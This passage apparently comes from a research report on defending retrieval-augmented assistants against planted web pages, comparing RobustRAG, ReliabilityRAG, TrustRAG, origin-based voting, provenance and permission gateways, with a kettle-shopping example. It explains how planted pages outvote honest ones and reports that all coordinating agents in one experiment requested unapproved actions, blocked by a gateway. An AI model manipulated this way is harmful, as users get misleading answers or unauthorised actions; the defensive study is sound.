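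The attacker often needs fewer than half of the pages. Honest pages that don't mention the switch don't count as votes, so if two of three honest pages don't mention it, two planted pages win by 2 to 1. Open recommendations are even easier to manipulate because the honest votes can split among several products. In one example, three of ten pages are planted, as in SearchGEO's consensus attacks, and all three recommend the Alder. If the seven honest pages split 2, 2, 2 and 1 among four other kettles, the Alder wins with 30 percent of the vote.

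With their defence, RobustRAG, Xiang and colleagues can prove that some answers will stay correct whatever text an attacker puts in a limited number of planted passages. Their experiments focus mainly on one planted passage in ten. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about the news, RobustRAG answered 71 percent correctly without an attack, and the proof covered 38 percent. The other 33 percent aren't necessarily vulnerable, but the proof doesn't guarantee them.

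In *CamoDocs* (August 2026), Jung, Zheng and colleagues planted ten documents per question, so malicious passages could outnumber honest ones among those retrieved. RobustRAG was ineffective, as expected from its assumptions.

### Votes by origin

The three planted pages about the switch win because the system counts pages. If it counts origins, meaning evidence roots rather than websites, the maker of the Alder gets one vote and the two honest testers get one each, so the correct answer wins 2 to 1.

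A partly independent report should count as a fraction of a vote. In the earlier example of partial copying, an additional report multiplied the odds of a fault by 1.33, compared with 3 for an independent one. Independent evidence adds up on a logarithmic scale, so the additional report is worth log 1.33 / log 3, or about a quarter of a vote.

Counting retrieved texts by origin requires knowing where they came from, which an attacker hides. It works well against copies that cite their source or share an owner, but much less well against three reviews that an attacker has carefully made to look unrelated.

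### Weighting by reliability

Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, use the search ranking as a sign of reliability. Their method has four steps:

1. The model answers from each passage separately, and the system drops any passage that yields "I don't know".
2. A second model checks every pair of answers for a contradiction.
3. The system finds the largest set of passages whose answers don't contradict one another, and breaks ties in favour of higher-ranked passages.
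4. The model reads the chosen passages together and writes the final answer.

In the paper's worked example, an attacker has corrupted two of five passages. Passages 1, 2 and 3 form one consistent set, and 1, 2 and 5 form another of the same size. The system picks the first set because passage 3 ranks above passage 5.

If the contradiction checker never made a mistake, this method would keep exactly the honest passages whenever fewer than half were malicious. With an imperfect checker, the proof holds only for sufficiently long lists in which at most one passage in five is malicious. Both results assume that honest passages rarely contradict one another, so in a real dispute the method may discard the smaller side.

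| Method | Clean | Attack in first passage | Attack in tenth passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.6% | 31.2% | 41.0% |
| RobustRAG | 60.4% | 57.6% | 59.4% |
| ReliabilityRAG | 66.0% | 59.6% | 65.4% |

*Correct answers from GPT-4o mini on Natural Questions, with ten passages.*

ReliabilityRAG barely reduces performance on clean questions here, and it does better than RobustRAG on long answers. On clean requests for biographies, it scored 80.1 out of 100, compared with 61.2 for RobustRAG and 81.0 with no defence. But these attacks put a command in only one passage out of ten, which makes it easy for the other passages to outvote it. Shen and colleagues report similar trends for false statements.

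The hedged kettle page would probably pass this check. "The Birch may boil faster" doesn't contradict "the Birch boils faster", so the page would be chosen and the model would read it beside the honest tests in the last step. RobustRAG's word-counting version never shows the model the passages together, so their tone is less likely to survive. Counting words also loses detail, which probably explains why this version writes weaker biographies.

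The two papers also differ on ranking. Xiang and colleagues don't treat it as reliable because attackers can manipulate it, while Shen and colleagues argue that search engines have spent decades making that difficult. For longer lists, Shen and colleagues give each passage 0.9 times the weight of the one above it. In a simple vote among five pages with those weights, the correct answer about the Birch's switch would still lose to three planted pages, which would hold 54 percent of the total weight if they ranked last and 66 percent if they ranked first.

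*TrustRAG* (2025) describes a defence that first removes suspicious clusters of similar passages, then resolves conflicts between the remaining passages and what the model already knows. The second stage mattered more, especially when only a few passages were malicious. But the defence can greatly reduce accuracy when the model has no relevant knowledge. Jung and colleagues tested it on NeoQA, a set of questions based on fictional content, without planting any malicious passages. It removed 91 percent of the retrieved documents, and the share of correct answers from Llama 3.1 8B fell from 29.1 to 5.8 percent. The same could happen with a question about a new kettle that the model knows nothing about.

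### Source policies and visible provenance

A source policy sets out which sources may settle which questions. The SearchGEO defence prompt contains one, but it leaves the model to judge whether a page is genuine. Software can apply a stricter policy by comparing the page's real web address with an approved list. SearchGEO's attacker couldn't use real government or university sites, so this check would have prevented the forged institutional pages from counting as approved sources, though they could still have influenced the answer as ordinary pages.

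Lists of approved sources suit questions that one record can settle, such as the amount of a refund. For a question about which kettle to buy, a list of established review sites would exclude an honest new site.

Showing provenance to the user is less restrictive. An assistant could write that three sites report a faulty switch but all rely on one owner's complaint. Chen and colleagues argue that providers should offer this with cheap models as well as expensive ones, because customers who pay less may otherwise get weaker protection without knowing it. None of these experiments measured whether people who see provenance make better decisions.

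Showing provenance to the *model* has not been enough. In *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, Boots replayed 12 workflows and showed the deciding agents the ancestry of each report, but the overall rate of violations didn't change. The sample is small, and many of these decisions were already wrong, so the display may still have improved some part of the process.

### Corrections that follow the copies

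Deleting a planted page doesn't remove its claim from summaries that people or agents have already written. Boots tested how to correct such summaries in 30 workflows, each with twelve Qwen3-4B agents that researched, checked and published short briefs. After misleading reports had spread, every agent received a correction notice and one chance to reconsider. One version of the notice identified only the original source, while the other also named the reports derived from it.

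| Result | Only the source named | Derived reports also named |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions still invalid | 52 of 360 (14.4%) | 29 of 360 (8.1%) |
| Invalid decisions put right | 31 of 83 | 54 of 83 |
| Invalid reports repaired | 16 of 63 | 36 of 63 |

The fall in invalid decisions is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002 after correction for multiple tests). Every agent received a notice in both versions, so wider coverage can't explain the fall. The longer notice may have helped just because it was more specific. Even the better version left 27 of the 63 reports wrong, and the experiment used only one small model.

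Clearing the agents' earlier conversations didn't help. Agents that kept their history gave correct, supported answers in 62 of 120 checks, and those that started afresh did so in 57. The lesson for a company is to record which documents each stored summary used, because without that record nobody can name the derived reports in a correction.

### Permission checks at execution

A permission check compares a requested action with a record of what the user has allowed. Its value depends on keeping that record outside the conversation, so that a persuasive message can't change it.

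In Boots's correction experiment, some notices also repeated the agents' current permissions and told them to check each action, with no demonstrated benefit. When the notices named the derived reports, 8.1 percent of decisions were invalid without these additions and 10.6 percent with them, a difference that chance could explain. In every version that began with misleading reports, all 90 coordinating agents still requested an unapproved action, and a separate gateway blocked every request.

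The gateway worked because it didn't depend on the agents' judgment, but for the same reason it can't correct a bad choice among permitted actions. A user who authorises an agent to buy a kettle for up to £50 has authorised both the Alder and the Birch, so the gateway would let a manipulated order through. Asking the user to confirm the order could help if the request shows the evidence behind the choice, but not if it shows only the price.

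### A procedure for judging a defence

A tester should compare the defended system with the same system undefended, on the same questions. Seven checks cover the main ways in which a good-looking result can mislead:

1. **Let the attacker adapt.** The attacker should know how the defence works and have a fixed number of attempts to rewrite the planted pages. Xiang and colleagues warn that a weak attack makes a defence look stronger than it is. In Jung and colleagues' tests, a simple filter for documents that repeat the user's question held every older attack below 12 percent, but it has nothing to match in a document that doesn't repeat the question.
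2. **Run clean cases.** These should include questions that the model can't answer from memory, since the cost of *TrustRAG*'s method was greatest there.
3. **Count false rejections.** The tester needs real but obscure products, honest new websites and legitimate software.
4. **Include true claims with justified hedges.** Minimal pairs can show whether the defence makes the model reject "tests suggest" more often when the evidence is the same.
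5. **Include legitimate minority views.** One page might report yesterday's safety recall while four older reviews call the kettle safe. A majority vote would get this wrong.
6. **Use several models.** Each should run in the framework that customers will use, because OpenClaw raised one model's vulnerability to forged authority and lowered that of two others.
7. **Use enough cases.** If an attack fails on all 44 questions, the true success rate could still be as high as 6.6 percent, at 95 percent confidence. After 300 failures, the limit is 1 percent.

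Clean cases, which contain no attack, usually need the largest sample. Suppose a defence stops an attack on 12 percent of questions and causes a new failure on 2 percent. A tester needs about 108 questions for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference with McNemar's test. If the defence makes right answers wrong on 5 percent of clean questions and wrong answers right on 2 percent, the tester needs about 610 clean questions for the same chance.

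The report should also state the attacker's access and budget, the added delay, and the uncertainty in each figure. Xu and colleagues recommend this because success rates from different papers often rest on different assumptions and can't be ranked against one another.

Suppose the kettle assistant's developer has tested two defences and got these invented results:

| Result | Defence A | Defence B |
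|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 5% | 12% |
| Correct answers to clean questions | 70% | 88% |
| Genuine new products rejected | 30% | 6% |

If planted pages affect 40 of every 1,000 questions, defence A allows 2 manipulated answers and defence B allows about 5. On the other 960 questions, A gives 672 correct answers and B gives 845. Choosing A over B therefore prevents about 3 manipulated answers but loses 173 correct ones.

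Let p be the share of questions under attack, s the attack success rate and c the share of clean questions answered correctly. If a manipulated answer does harm H and a lost correct answer does harm L, A is the better choice only when:

p(s_B − s_A)H > (1 − p)(c_B − c_A)L

With these figures, A would be the better choice only if a manipulated answer were more than about 62 times as harmful as a lost correct one. That seems unlikely for kettles, so B is the better choice despite its higher attack success rate. For an agent that makes payments and faces attacks on half of its tasks, the same results would favour A once the ratio passed 2.6.
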